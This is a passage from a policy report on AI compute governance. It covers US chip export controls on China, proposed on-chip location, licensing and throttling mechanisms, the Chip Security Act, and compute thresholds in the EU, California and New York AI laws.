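|---|---|---|
| Limit for one data centre's Chinese customers | 760 | Morrison Foerster, converted |
| Huawei's Horinger campus | about 100,000 | Cottier and Bye, converted |
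| NVIDIA chips smuggled to China in 2024 | over 100,000 chips, unconverted | cited by Epoch AI |
| Expected Chinese production in 2026 | about 450,000 | Khawam |
| Most that the January 2026 rule would allow | about 900,000 | Khawam |
| Owned by Chinese companies, end of 2025 | about 1 million | Epoch AI |
| Available to Chinese companies abroad, 2026 | about 1 million | ServerNews |
| SpaceX's Colossus 2 | almost 1.5 million | Epoch AI |
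| World total, end of 2025 | about 20 million | Epoch AI |

One American site has more computing power than all the AI chips that Chinese companies legally owned a year earlier. Based on the table, rental appears to have been a much larger gap in the controls than smuggling, unless the smuggling estimates are badly wrong. So the November rule probably matters more than anything BIS could have done at the border.

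### Why are Chinese models so close behind?

The gap in models is much smaller than the gap in chips. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about AI research, calculated on 3 December 2026 that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model with downloadable weights, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that models with downloadable weights were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a commentary on the Chinese industry, gives a range of three to six months for the American lead before November's restrictions and suggests that the lead will grow to nine months.

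By a rough calculation, China's lag is surprisingly small given the gap in chips. Frontier training compute grows fivefold a year and methods become perhaps three times as efficient, so a year of progress is equivalent to a 15-fold increase in compute. A three-month lag then corresponds to having about half as much compute, and a lag of six or seven months to having about a quarter. But the five largest American owners have about 14 times as many AI chips as all Chinese companies combined, or about seven times as many if the chips that Chinese companies rent are included in their total.

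Some of the difference comes from how the owners use their chips. The American companies use much of their compute to serve customers around the world, and final training runs account for only a small share of what developers spend on research. A Chinese developer that concentrated its chips on one good model could keep up for some time, but it would run fewer experiments and serve fewer people.

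Distillation from American models probably explains another part. A distilled model may also do better on familiar benchmarks than on unfamiliar work, in which case the three-month figure is too low. The larger gap in cybersecurity is consistent with this, though different people made the two measurements, which could differ for many other reasons.

Factors other than chips also affect how far behind a developer is. Raschka found that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind the frontier, twice as far behind as Kimi. Amazon owns a large share of the world's AI chips, and no export control restricts it. If a company with that much compute can trail a Chinese competitor, the lag of Chinese models can't be a reliable measure of how much the controls have slowed them.

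Isolating the effect of the controls would require knowing how good Chinese models would be without them, and too much else changed at the same time to tell. Chinese companies kept using chips they had bought legally before each tightening, and they rented chips abroad. The Chinese government told them not to buy chips that the US government had just allowed. The limits also changed so often that few versions lasted long enough to show an effect, particularly since a new data centre takes about two years to build.

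The November 2026 rule could have been a better test because it could remove a large, measurable amount of compute all at once. But Parekh points out that American companies and the government acted against smuggling, rental and distillation in the same month. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, it will be hard to tell which of the three mattered. If they don't, the result will be more informative, because it would suggest that Chinese developers can progress with much less American help than most people assume.

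Chinese companies' own statements are the most direct evidence that the controls slow them down. Tencent's president said the November rule would delay its next model. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Alibaba's top AI scientist gave at most a 20% chance that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese within five years, and named the shortage of compute as the main reason. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, presented that forecast to Congress, according to Khawam. Pottinger supports the controls and will have chosen quotations that help his case, but the scientist had no obvious reason to understate his own country's prospects. The controls have probably slowed Chinese AI, so far by months rather than years.

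### Did the controls speed up China's chip industry?

David Sacks, as the White House's AI adviser, defended chip sales to China by arguing that export controls give the United States a temporary advantage but permanently reduce its influence. Chinese companies that can't buy from NVIDIA will buy from Huawei or Cambricon, he argued, and the revenue will pay for better chips. Chinese programmers will learn to use those chips, and eventually China will need nothing that the United States could withhold. Huawei has become more important, and Parekh describes it as increasingly central to the options left for Chinese developers after the November restrictions.

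However, this argument works only if more sales lead to more chips, and Chinese factories currently seem to be limited by equipment rather than demand. Chinese companies have asked for millions of American chips, while Chinese factories were expected to make the equivalent of about 450,000 H200s in 2026, so Huawei can presumably sell whatever it makes. A ban on NVIDIA's chips may raise Huawei's prices and persuade investors to back new factories, but those factories would still lack advanced lithography machines.

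The Chinese government's behaviour is also evidence against the idea that chip sales would keep China dependent on American suppliers. It has reportedly made companies buy Chinese chips alongside imported ones, which guarantees customers for Huawei whatever the US decides. Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, told state media that even with NVIDIA's chips, "our determination to pursue independent innovation will remain unwavering", as quoted by Khawam. Under that policy, China would use American chips to train models now while it continued to build its own industry.

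Sacks's argument works better as a warning against partial controls. If the United States withholds chips while its allies sell the machines to make them, Chinese chipmakers get a protected market and the means to supply it. The MATCH Act is meant to close that gap. The controls have probably made China more eager to make its own chips but less able to do so, and so far the second effect has been larger. Nobody can be confident about the longer term. A Chinese lithography machine that worked well would weaken every later restriction, including any adopted for safety.

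### What a policy aimed at a rival can teach about safety

Some of this experience applies directly to restricting chips for safety. The export controls confirm that a government with influence over a few manufacturers can keep a very large country short of computing power for years. NVIDIA twice designed chips to fit just under a technical limit so that it could keep selling to Chinese buyers, and chip designers would have the same incentive under any rule with a fixed threshold. Officials restricted chip sales for four years before writing a specific rule for rentals, and a safety regime that covered only sales would probably have the same gap.

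Such a policy can also be unstable. Within about a year, the United States issued a worldwide licensing system, abandoned it, banned the H20, allowed the H20 and then allowed a chip almost seven times as powerful. It changed course partly because it treated chips as a subject for trade negotiations. A safety restriction would need to last through changes of government and periods when selling chips is profitable, and nothing since 2025 suggests that this would be easy.

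In other respects the export controls are a poor test. They aim to keep one country behind another, so officials can call them a success if the gap is wide, but safety depends on what the weaker side can do in absolute terms. Horinger has a small fraction of Colossus 2's capacity, but its 100,000 or so H100-equivalents could match the estimated training compute of Grok 4 in about four and a half months, if Huawei devoted the whole campus to one run and reached 40% utilisation. The November limit of 760 H100s is strict for frontier models, but that many chips could complete a training run the size of AlphaFold 2's in about three hours.

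BIS names some dangers that also worry safety researchers, including AI that helps develop weapons of mass destruction. But it controls who can have the chips without regard to how carefully they develop AI. American companies keep their exemption in the five newly restricted countries even if they are reckless. The policy therefore provides no evidence on whether a government can make its own leading developers slow down, which most of the safety proposals would require.

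Chinese developers stayed close to American ones partly through distillation, because American companies kept training stronger models and selling access to them. If every developer in the world faced the same limit on training, there would be no stronger model to copy, and small stocks of chips would be less useful than they have been to China. But a worldwide limit could be harder to achieve than the export controls, since the United States has had most of the supply chain on its side, has had only a few countries to exclude, and has not had to restrain itself.

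For safety, the most important result may be that the controls made near-frontier models harder to build but did not stop Chinese companies from building them and giving them away. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is about three months behind the frontier, is free to download, so anyone in the world can obtain it without buying the chips used to train it.

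## Can chips report their location or enforce limits themselves?

An export licence governs the sale of chips, but after they arrive, BIS relies mostly on paperwork and investigators to check whether they are still where the buyer promised. Advocates hope to automate part of this work with hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are functions in a chip or server that report on its use or limit it. Some existing AI chips could probably verify their approximate location with little more than new software. Reliably measuring a chip's computation, or disabling the chip when its licence expires, would need hardware that does not exist yet.

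Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, sorts 20 proposed mechanisms into four grades. "Currently deployable" means a working version exists, and "near-term" means engineers could build one without new research. "Requires R&D" covers plausible ideas without a working prototype, and "speculative" covers ideas with no clear way to build them. The grades are one computer scientist's reading of the published literature. Where sources disagreed, Ansari chose the more cautious grade.

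### Checking where a chip is

A location check measures how long a signal takes to reach a chip and return. The manufacturer stores a secret key inside each chip and gives the matching public key to whoever runs the checks, which could be the manufacturer itself or a regulator. A server in a known place then sends the chip a new random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back. The server uses the public key to confirm that this particular chip replied, and records how long the exchange took.

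Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 km a second, or 200 km a millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, half of that time is the journey in one direction:

**maximum distance = 200 km × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km**

The chip is usually much closer than that, because cables rarely run straight and network equipment adds delays. Both can only make a chip seem farther away than it is. A fast reply therefore proves that the chip is nearby, but a slow one could come from a chip in China or from one in the right building with a poor connection.

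Suppose a server in Singapore gets a reply in 10 milliseconds from a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia. The Chinese island of Hainan is almost 2,000 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take about 20 milliseconds, and the regulator can rule out China. The same result from a server in Seoul would not rule it out, because Beijing is only about 950 km away. The Seoul server would need a reply within 3 milliseconds or so, which puts the chip within 300 km. (Some radio links are faster than fibre, so a strict regulator would use the speed of light in a vacuum. That widens the 10-millisecond circle to 1,500 km, which still excludes Hainan.)

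A smuggler gains nothing by relaying the messages through a computer close to the server, because the detour only adds time. To cheat, the smuggler would need the chip's secret key, so that another machine could answer in the chip's place. The check is therefore about as secure as the part of the chip that protects the key.

Ansari rates the software version of this check as near-term and says a tamper-resistant hardware version needs R&D. The H100 already has a secure area that could do the signing. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide network would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. One million dollars is about the price of 25 H100s with their share of a server. Alphabet, Google's parent company, may already do something similar. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*,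 two sources told Reuters that Alphabet tracks its own AI chips across its data centres to protect them from theft.

A location check cannot show who is using a chip. H100s in Malaysia would pass every check even if a Chinese company were renting them, and renting seems to have been a larger gap in the export controls than smuggling. The check also would not stop a smuggled chip from working. The seller would learn that the chip had stopped reporting its location, but someone would still have to find out why.

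### Reporting what a chip has done

A signed report of use would show how much a chip has computed. A counter inside the chip would add up its operations, the secure area would sign the total, and a regulator would combine the reports from many chips. In the earlier example of 10,000 H100s running for 100 days, each chip would report about 3.5 × 10^21 operations, for a total of 3.5 × 10^25. The regulator could compare that total with the amount the developer declared.

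The total alone would not show whether the chips had trained one large model or answered customers' questions for 100 days. The reports would also need to show which chips had worked together and, preferably, what they had worked on. The H100 can already sign a statement about the software it is running, a feature NVIDIA built for cloud customers who don't want to trust the machine's owner. But Ansari notes that this feature does not cover work shared among several GPUs, and a frontier training run uses thousands. NVIDIA has suggested that later chips would remove this limit.

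Engineers have proposed three ways to build the counter. The cheapest is to reuse the counters H100s already have for operations, memory accesses and traffic between chips. But NVIDIA intended those for finding faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against a dishonest owner because firmware (the software that controls the hardware directly) can access them.

Another design spreads 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each with its own counter. At 40,000 transistors each, the blocks would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. Ansari suspects the blocks would need to be larger than the published ones, because engineers would have to add protection against someone who measured a block's power use or disturbed its voltage.

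The most ambitious proposal puts a separate "guarantee processor" in a sealed enclosure with the AI chip and routes all the chip's data through that processor. Engineers could then concentrate their defences on one enclosure instead of 10,000 blocks. However, the design would also create a single point of failure, and nobody has published an estimate of how much the routing would slow the chip. Ansari rates every form of on-chip counting as requiring R&D.

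### Licences that expire

An operating licence goes further, because the chip stops or slows down without one. The manufacturer builds the licensor's public key permanently into the chip. When the chip needs a new licence, it generates a random number and sends it to the licensor, who signs the number together with a computing allowance. The chip checks the signature and counts down the allowance as it works. Each licence matches one random number, so the owner can't reuse an old one.

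An allowance of 10^21 operations, for example, would last an H100 about 29 days at 40% utilisation. If the licensor refused to renew the allowance after learning that someone had smuggled the chip, the chip would keep working for up to a month. Smaller allowances would shorten that period, but a breakdown at the licensor's office would then interrupt honest customers sooner.

An expired licence could slow a chip instead of switching it off. Ansari describes a proposal from the research organisation RAND that would cut a GPU to 1% of its normal performance. At that speed, a 100-day training run would take 27 years. Intel has already used a similar idea commercially, selling a product that unlocks features of its processors for customers who pay. But those customers have far less reason to attack the lock than a government that cannot buy AI chips legally.

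The licensor could be the seller, one government or a group of governments that must all sign. Joint control would prevent any one country from disabling everyone else's chips, but Ansari rates it as speculative. It has no prototype, and its advocates have not settled what should happen if one government fails to reply. The licence itself requires R&D. Ansari separately rates the political feasibility of remote disablement as speculative too, because many countries would not accept it.

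### Limiting the links between chips

Chips could also have built-in limits on how fast they exchange data. BIS once asked for public comments on a rule that would allow fast links only within an approved group of chips, called a pod, and less than 1 gigabyte a second to any chip outside it. A manufacturer could fix each pod's members at the factory, so that nobody would need to hold a key. Alternatively, a licensor could approve changes later.

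The restriction would be severe. The H100's NVLink connection can copy a trillion 16-bit weights in a few seconds, but at 1 gigabyte a second that would take 33 minutes.

Pod size matters as much as the speed limit. If each pod contained 72 chips, as NVIDIA's current racks do, the chips could divide the copy among themselves and send it in under half a minute. Small pods would hamper scientists who use large clusters for ordinary research. According to Ansari, nobody has published an analysis of which limit would prevent frontier training while still allowing such work. Developers are also learning to train models with much less communication, which may make any fixed limit obsolete. Ansari rates link limits built into chips as speculative but considers external limits on cluster size near-term.

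### Slowing AI work without shutting the chip down

If a chip can only be switched on or off, officials have no middle option when they are unsure how serious a problem is. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) proposes controls that would slow AI work by restricting the chip's memory. Ma and Forzani tested the idea in a detailed software simulation of NVIDIA's A100, the predecessor of the H100, but have not built a chip.

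Their design depends on the difference between two phases of inference. During prefill, a language model reads the user's prompt, and the chip reuses the same data many times. During decode, the model writes its answer one fragment at a time, and the chip spends much of its time waiting for data. Three of the four controls act on the L2 cache, a store of recently used data that all the chip's cores share. The fourth acts on small memories inside the cores. The table shows how much speed the simulated chip lost at the deepest setting of each control.

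| Control | Loss in prefill | Loss in decode |
|---|---|---|
| L2 cache reduced to an eighth of its size | 80% | 3% |
| L2 delay increased eightfold | 3% | 80% |
| L2 output reduced to an eighth of its rate | 66% | 19% |
| Access to the cores' own memory reduced to an eighth | 63% | 17% |

No single control slows both phases much, so slowing a whole chatbot service would require at least two. Even with an 80% loss of speed, 10,000 chips do as much work as 2,000 normal ones, which is still a large cluster.

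The results are better on precision and overhead. Ma and Forzani ran six other kinds of GPU program, including scientific computing and graphics, and the cache controls affected them far less than they affected the language model. The exception was a physics calculation, which the control on the cores' own memory slowed. Switching off whole cores slowed nearly everything. Each control would add roughly 10,000 one-bit storage elements or fewer, a negligible amount on a modern GPU. Each changes its setting in one clock cycle, and the slowest takes about 80,000 cycles to have its full effect. Ma and Forzani give this as around 50 milliseconds, but at the A100's clock speed it is about 57 microseconds.

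Ma and Forzani consider an AI agent that misbehaves during use, and they tested only inference. Prefill resembles training in that both reuse data heavily, but a regulator who wanted to slow a training run would need separate evidence. They also leave open how to know when to slow a chip. A detector on the chip would have to recognise dangerous behaviour, which researchers cannot yet do reliably. The alternative is a signed command from a trusted authority, which requires someone to choose the authority and protect its key, as with a licence.

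### How close these mechanisms are to use

| Mechanism | Who holds the keys | What exists | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location check | Each chip holds a secret key; the seller or a regulator checks replies | Signing hardware in the H100 | Near-term in software; tamper-resistant hardware requires R&D |
| Signed reports of use | The same | Counters, and software reports for single GPUs | Requires R&D |
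| Expiring licences | The seller, a government or several governments | Paid unlocking of processor features | Requires R&D; joint control is speculative |
| Link limits | Nobody if fixed at the factory, otherwise a licensor | Fast links within pods, but no enforced limit outside them | Speculative on chips; near-term for external limits |
| Slowing AI work | Whoever may send the signed command | A simulation | Remote slowing in general requires R&D |

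Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop full on-chip mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough data centres to have the new chips. On that timeline, if the companies had started at the end of 2026, the mechanisms would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. The counters and licences that treaty advocates most want are among the least mature items in the table. Legislators have so far focused on location reporting, the only function that sellers might be able to add soon.

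### The Chip Security Act

Eight U.S. House members from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. It would require companies such as NVIDIA to add location-verification technology to chips before exporting them, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The bill as drafted allows for facility inspections, company statements or signals from the chips themselves, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The strictest version would require a GPU to signal its location whenever it came online.

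The act is not yet law, but it is now part of the annual defence bill, along with the AI OVERWATCH Act and the MATCH Act. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reports that the House Rules Committee was due to consider the negotiated text on 9 December, before final votes in both chambers. It also reports concern that linking the bill to a temporary budget measure could increase the risk of a government shutdown.

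The chip industry opposes the tracking requirement. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called it "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor of the act and a former physicist who has designed chips, told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that NVIDIA's representatives had privately said otherwise. Newsroom America's summary of the interview quotes him as saying that when technical safeguards came up, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". He added that they never put it in writing. NVIDIA did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

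Foster wants the bill to pass, and nobody else has confirmed the conversation, so his account is weak evidence by itself. But it is consistent with what independent experts told Reuters in 2025, that the technology for tracking chips was readily available and much of it was already in NVIDIA's products. In December 2025 NVIDIA announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate what country the chips are in. The company would not discuss whether it could prevent smuggling.

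The industry's word "infeasible" is hard to defend for the bill as a whole, since companies can make statements and inspectors can visit buildings. The word could apply only to automatic signals, and published estimates suggest that even those would take a modest engineering project. "Untested" is fairer, because neither Fleet Intelligence nor Alphabet's example shows how a location check would perform when the owner was trying to defeat it. A customer who installs Fleet Intelligence wants it to work, and Alphabet has no reason to deceive itself about its own chips.

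Both sides have money at stake. According to Slashdot's *US Bill Would Mandate AI Chip Location Tracking to Thwart China*, six companies that track shipments of sensitive technology have signed a letter supporting the bill. They would presumably gain customers if it passed, while chipmakers would bear the costs and might lose sales.

One supporter of location checks made a more modest and believable claim to Reuters, that they would separate chips that were very likely not smuggled from those that warranted investigation. BIS could then focus its investigators on the second group. More than 100,000 chips may be smuggled in a year, so even a check that some owners could defeat would save a great deal of work.

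### Could owners defeat them?

Every hardware-enabled mechanism has to work in a machine owned by someone who might try to cheat. Ansari argues that the right level of protection depends on who the owner is. A company trying to avoid fees or reporting duties would mostly attack software, and manufacturers already have fairly good defences against that, such as firmware that only they can sign. A well-funded criminal group could also attack the chip itself with commercial laboratory equipment. A government could take chips apart and alter their circuits, though Ansari thinks it would be too expensive to do this to thousands of chips one at a time.

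For companies and criminals, Ansari's standard is that cheating should cost more than complying. That standard is hard to meet for AI chips because they are so expensive. If a chip and its share of a server cost $40,000, a buyer who cannot get one legally might spend several thousand dollars more to unlock it, so a lock that is adequate for a payment card would not be adequate for an AI chip.

Ansari would settle for detecting tampering by governments rather than preventing it, as nuclear inspectors do with seals. That is reasonable if inspectors can later examine the chips, for instance under a treaty. It does little for export controls, because no American inspector will examine smuggled chips in a Chinese military data centre.

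An attack does the most damage if it works on every chip at once. Each chip has its own key for location checks, so someone who extracts one key can impersonate only that chip. But someone who stole a licensor's signing key could issue valid licences for every chip. Ansari worries most about an attacker inserting a weakness during design, packaging or manufacture, which would affect a whole production run.

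### Chips already in use

New mechanisms would not automatically apply to existing chips. Manufacturers cannot add security blocks or sealed enclosures to chips already in data centres, and those chips will remain usable until their owners retire them.

Location checks are the main exception, because a software update could add them to H100s that already have the necessary secure area. Honest owners might install the update if NVIDIA made it a condition of support, but smugglers would not. A regulator would notice that a smuggled chip wasn't reporting only if it had a record of every chip and expected each one to report. The checks would therefore work best with a chip registry, which Ansari also rates as near-term.

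### Security risks and foreign buyers' distrust

NVIDIA's public position is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign page supporting the bill, replies that the bill's text explicitly rules out requiring any of these. That reply is fair for location checks, because a chip that signs a random number gives outsiders no new way to control it. The checks do add software that could contain mistakes, and they tell someone where the owner's equipment is.

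Licences and remote slowing, by contrast, are designed to let somebody outside the data centre restrict the chip. An attacker who blocked the renewal messages or broke into the licensor's systems could stop many chips at once, including those that run ordinary businesses. Smaller allowances would tighten the restriction, but they would also make such an attack take effect sooner. Several independent licensors would be harder to compromise all at once, but if all of them had to sign, a mistake by any one could cause a shutdown.

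Foreign buyers also worry that the US government could legally order companies to disable chips in another country during a dispute, since most of the companies that would build these functions are American. By contrast, the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites with governments' consent and, as Ansari points out, has no power to switch off a reactor from abroad. Beijing cited security when it told Chinese companies not to buy the H20. When Congress moved to put the three bills into the defence package in July, Beijing also called the American chip measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

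Buyers who distrust American chips have few alternatives for now, because Huawei produces far less computing power than NVIDIA. This gives the United States some freedom to require location checks without losing many sales. Full licensing could not be widespread until the 2030s, and that freedom will shrink if Chinese production grows before then.

Buyers may also find it hard to believe the promise that there will be no kill switch. Foster said in 2025 that he wanted chips not to start without a proper export licence, and that this would be harder to build than location checks. In November 2026 he told MIT Technology Review that he would introduce a stricter bill in the new year. It would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, and someone would have to verify the licence before the chip could connect. The Chip Security Act does not contain that power, but a foreign government choosing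 chips for the next five years has to consider what Congress might add later.

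## How do controls on hardware fit with rules on models?

Even if a chip reported its location and total computation, a government would still need rules on models to find out whether the model trained on it could help someone attack a power grid. Most advocates of compute governance want both kinds of rule. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), for example, presents its plan for supervising compute as a complement to rules on developers.

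### What model rules require

Testing, also called evaluation, means finding out what a model can do and how easily users can get around its safeguards. In a safety plan, which several laws call a framework, a developer says which abilities it would consider dangerous, how it will look for them and what it will do if it finds them. An incident report is a notice to the authorities that something has gone wrong, such as a model breaking into another company's computers. Security rules require developers to protect a model's weights from theft. The strictest rule is approval before release, which requires a developer to get permission from a government or a licensed auditor before the public can use the model.

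Most existing laws do not require models to be approved. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, lets developers design their own safety plans but requires them to publish the plans and report serious incidents. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, call this a way out of an "evidence dilemma", in which a government that acts too early may lock in bad rules and one that waits may act too late. The reports should give later lawmakers better evidence, but publishing a weak plan does not make a model safer.

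### Four cases

| Case | Hardware controls | Model rules |
|---|---|---|
| Secret large training run | Can reveal a big cluster or deny it chips | Do little until officials learn of the model |
| Risky release by a known laboratory | Do little, short of cutting off the laboratory's chips | Can require tests, and block the release if the law allows |
| Misuse of an open-weight model | Can limit only large-scale use | Can require tests before release, but do little afterwards |
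| Small specialised biological model | Do almost nothing | Can work if the law covers such models whatever their size |

A developer who hides a training run won't send the government a safety plan for it. Ansari points out that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on developers' own compute figures, and that none has an independent technical way to check them. Hardware evidence is much more useful for finding hidden runs, because a hidden cluster still needs chips and electricity. But electricity use alone can't show what a cluster is doing, because climate simulations and financial models also keep large computers busy for long periods. Ansari found no published study of how often power-based detection would raise a false alarm. Inspectors would still have to enter a suspicious site or see its records.

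When a known laboratory plans a risky release, the government already knows who has the chips and roughly what they are for. The same chips can run a dangerous model or a harmless one, and publishing a model's weights takes hardly any computing power. Only tests of the model can show whether it is safe to release. A rule that applies only at public release leaves a gap, because a company may use a dangerous model internally for months first.

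Neither approach works well once someone has downloaded an open-weight model. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examined 20 ways to govern models in use and found that commercial technology already existed for 15 of them. But these work only if the company running the model cooperates and the user isn't too skilled. Fine-tuning can remove controls built into the model. Controls run by an online platform can survive fine-tuning, but they don't apply to someone who runs the model on their own chips. The best chance to intervene is therefore before release, when testers can fine-tune the model to see what it would do without its safeguards.

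Small biological models are the hardest case for compute governance. A hundred H100s could match the training compute of AlphaFold 2, about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, in less than a day. To address this, Executive Order 14110 set a much lower reporting threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, but AlphaFold 2 would have fallen below even that. A Senate bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, named biology, chemistry, nuclear development and cyber capabilities as areas of concern, but it covered a specialised model only if its training also took more than 10^26 operations. That is over 30,000 times as much as AlphaFold 2 needed, so the bill would have missed nearly all specialised models in those areas.

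A better rule for biological models would depend on their training data or purpose. Officials would then have to find developers without chip records, perhaps through research funders or suppliers of sensitive data.

### How a compute threshold connects the two

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. Governments can use this measure of hardware use to decide which models to examine more closely. A developer adds up the operations in its training run, and if the total passes the threshold, it has to meet requirements that smaller developers don't, such as testing for dangerous abilities. The test results, not the compute figure, should then determine what safeguards the model needs.

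The table compares three laws. The last row uses the earlier example of 10,000 H100s at 40% utilisation.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
| Status | In force | In force | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Main duties | Test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the model | Publish and follow a safety plan, publish a report on each new model | Similar to California's |
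| Deadline for reporting incidents | Without undue delay | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Approval needed before release | No | No | No |
| Time for 10,000 H100s to reach the threshold | 29 days | 289 days | 289 days |

Running the 10,000 H100s for 100 days would produce a model trained with 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold but below both American ones. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model above its threshold has "high impact capabilities" and so poses a systemic risk, meaning a risk of widespread harm. The developer can contest this, and the European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it considers the model equally capable.

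The American laws also take account of a company's size. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, an estimated five to eight companies. A small company with a very capable model therefore has fewer duties than a large company with the same model. This protects start-ups, but it applies lighter rules to a model that is just as dangerous.

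California's fines are also small for companies of this size. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* puts the cap at $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company with the full duties. New York lets its Department of Financial Services write and enforce detailed rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois passed a similar law in mid-2026. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) suggests that the state laws could become a national standard in practice if Congress does not act.

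Hardware records could help inspectors check the compute figures that developers declare, but only roughly. Suppose a developer used 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP but declared 9 × 10^25 to stay below the American thresholds. An inspector who knew exactly how many chips the developer had used, and for how long, would still have to estimate utilisation. If utilisation was actually 40% and the inspector allowed for anything from 30% to 50%, the estimate would run from 8 × 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, and the false declaration would look plausible. Inspectors could easily use the same records to catch a developer who had understated its compute tenfold. To catch smaller understatements, they would need the developer's own logs or reliable counters on the chips.

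### Is compute a good filter?

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler argue that training compute is a good first filter for finding general-purpose models that deserve scrutiny, but that it should be one tool among several. Compute is correlated with capability and is easy to measure. Developers also know roughly how much they will use before training starts, when there is no model to test yet.

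Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher, argues that compute is a poor measure of risk. As Ansari summarises the argument, the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, and more compute does not always mean more risk. How people use a model matters too. Critics of SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, similarly warned that a fixed threshold might cover routine models while missing smaller ones that more efficient training had made dangerous (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

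Some examples support Hooker's view. Grok 4 had the largest known training run but no clear lead over smaller models, and AlphaFold 2 outperformed human experts with a tiny fraction of the compute. Developers can also deliberately stay below a threshold. Ansari cites four methods that the researchers Pistillo and Villalobos identified: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding an existing model, and using unusually large amounts of compute for inference.

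The last of these is the most awkward for regulators. A model can often do better if it reasons for longer or tries a problem many times and keeps the best answer. Ansari suggests that, with these methods, a developer might need only 10^24 FLOP of training for an ability that would otherwise take 10^26. At 40% utilisation, 1,000 H100s could complete the smaller run in 29 days, and the model would be well below all three thresholds.

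Adding inference to the total would complicate the threshold. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) notes that the threshold would then depend on how somebody used the model as well as on the model itself. The same model might be below the threshold for one customer and above it for another. The paper also suggests that the loophole may be limited, because extra inference stops helping at some point unless researchers find ways to use it. A developer who used 100,000 times the usual inference compute on a model as capable as GPT-4 might waste most of it.

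Hooker's criticism is strongest against a law that treats compute as proof of danger. Heim and Koessler propose a weaker use of compute, for which the harm from a mistake depends on what happens to models above the threshold. If a harmless model is above it, the developer loses a little time and money under a law that requires tests, but everyone loses a useful model under a law that bans training. Dangerous models below the threshold are a harder problem for both policies, because nobody has a legal duty to examine them.

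Compute thresholds make more sense for supervising training than for approving releases. Compute is one of the few relevant things a regulator can know before training. Once the model is trained, testers can examine it directly, and a law based on compute alone would leave out better evidence. A government could reasonably use compute to decide who must report a planned training run, and test results to decide what happens to the finished model.

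Current thresholds will also cover many more models as training runs grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that by the end of 2028, 165 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP and 81 would exceed 10^26, which could be a lot of work for a small regulator. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes a common legal solution, in which the legislature sets a general definition and an agency updates the technical details.

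### Cloud providers as intermediaries

Since most frontier developers rent their chips, a cloud company is often the only outsider that can see a training run while it is happening. Heim, Fist and colleagues propose that these companies help secure models against theft and act as record keepers, verifiers and enforcers. They compare these roles to the duties of airlines, which check passengers' identities, keep records and refuse to carry certain people.

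As a record keeper, the provider would note who its large customers are and how much compute they use, most of which it already knows from billing. As a verifier, it would check customers' identities and compare what they say about a training run with what the chips appear to be doing. As an enforcer, it would refuse service to a developer who lacked a required licence, or shut down an unlawful system.

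A provider can count compute in chip-hours. At 40% utilisation, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million H100-hours. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim in which providers, without looking at a customer's code or data, would issue a warning when the customer reached a set fraction of a threshold. If the threshold were 10^26 FLOP and the warning came at half of it, a customer would trigger the warning after about 35 million H100-hours. But a customer who divided the run equally among four providers would use only about 17 million at each, and none of them would notice. To detect the run, the providers would have to pool their records, perhaps through the regulator. Splitting a run does, however, make it slower and more difficult.

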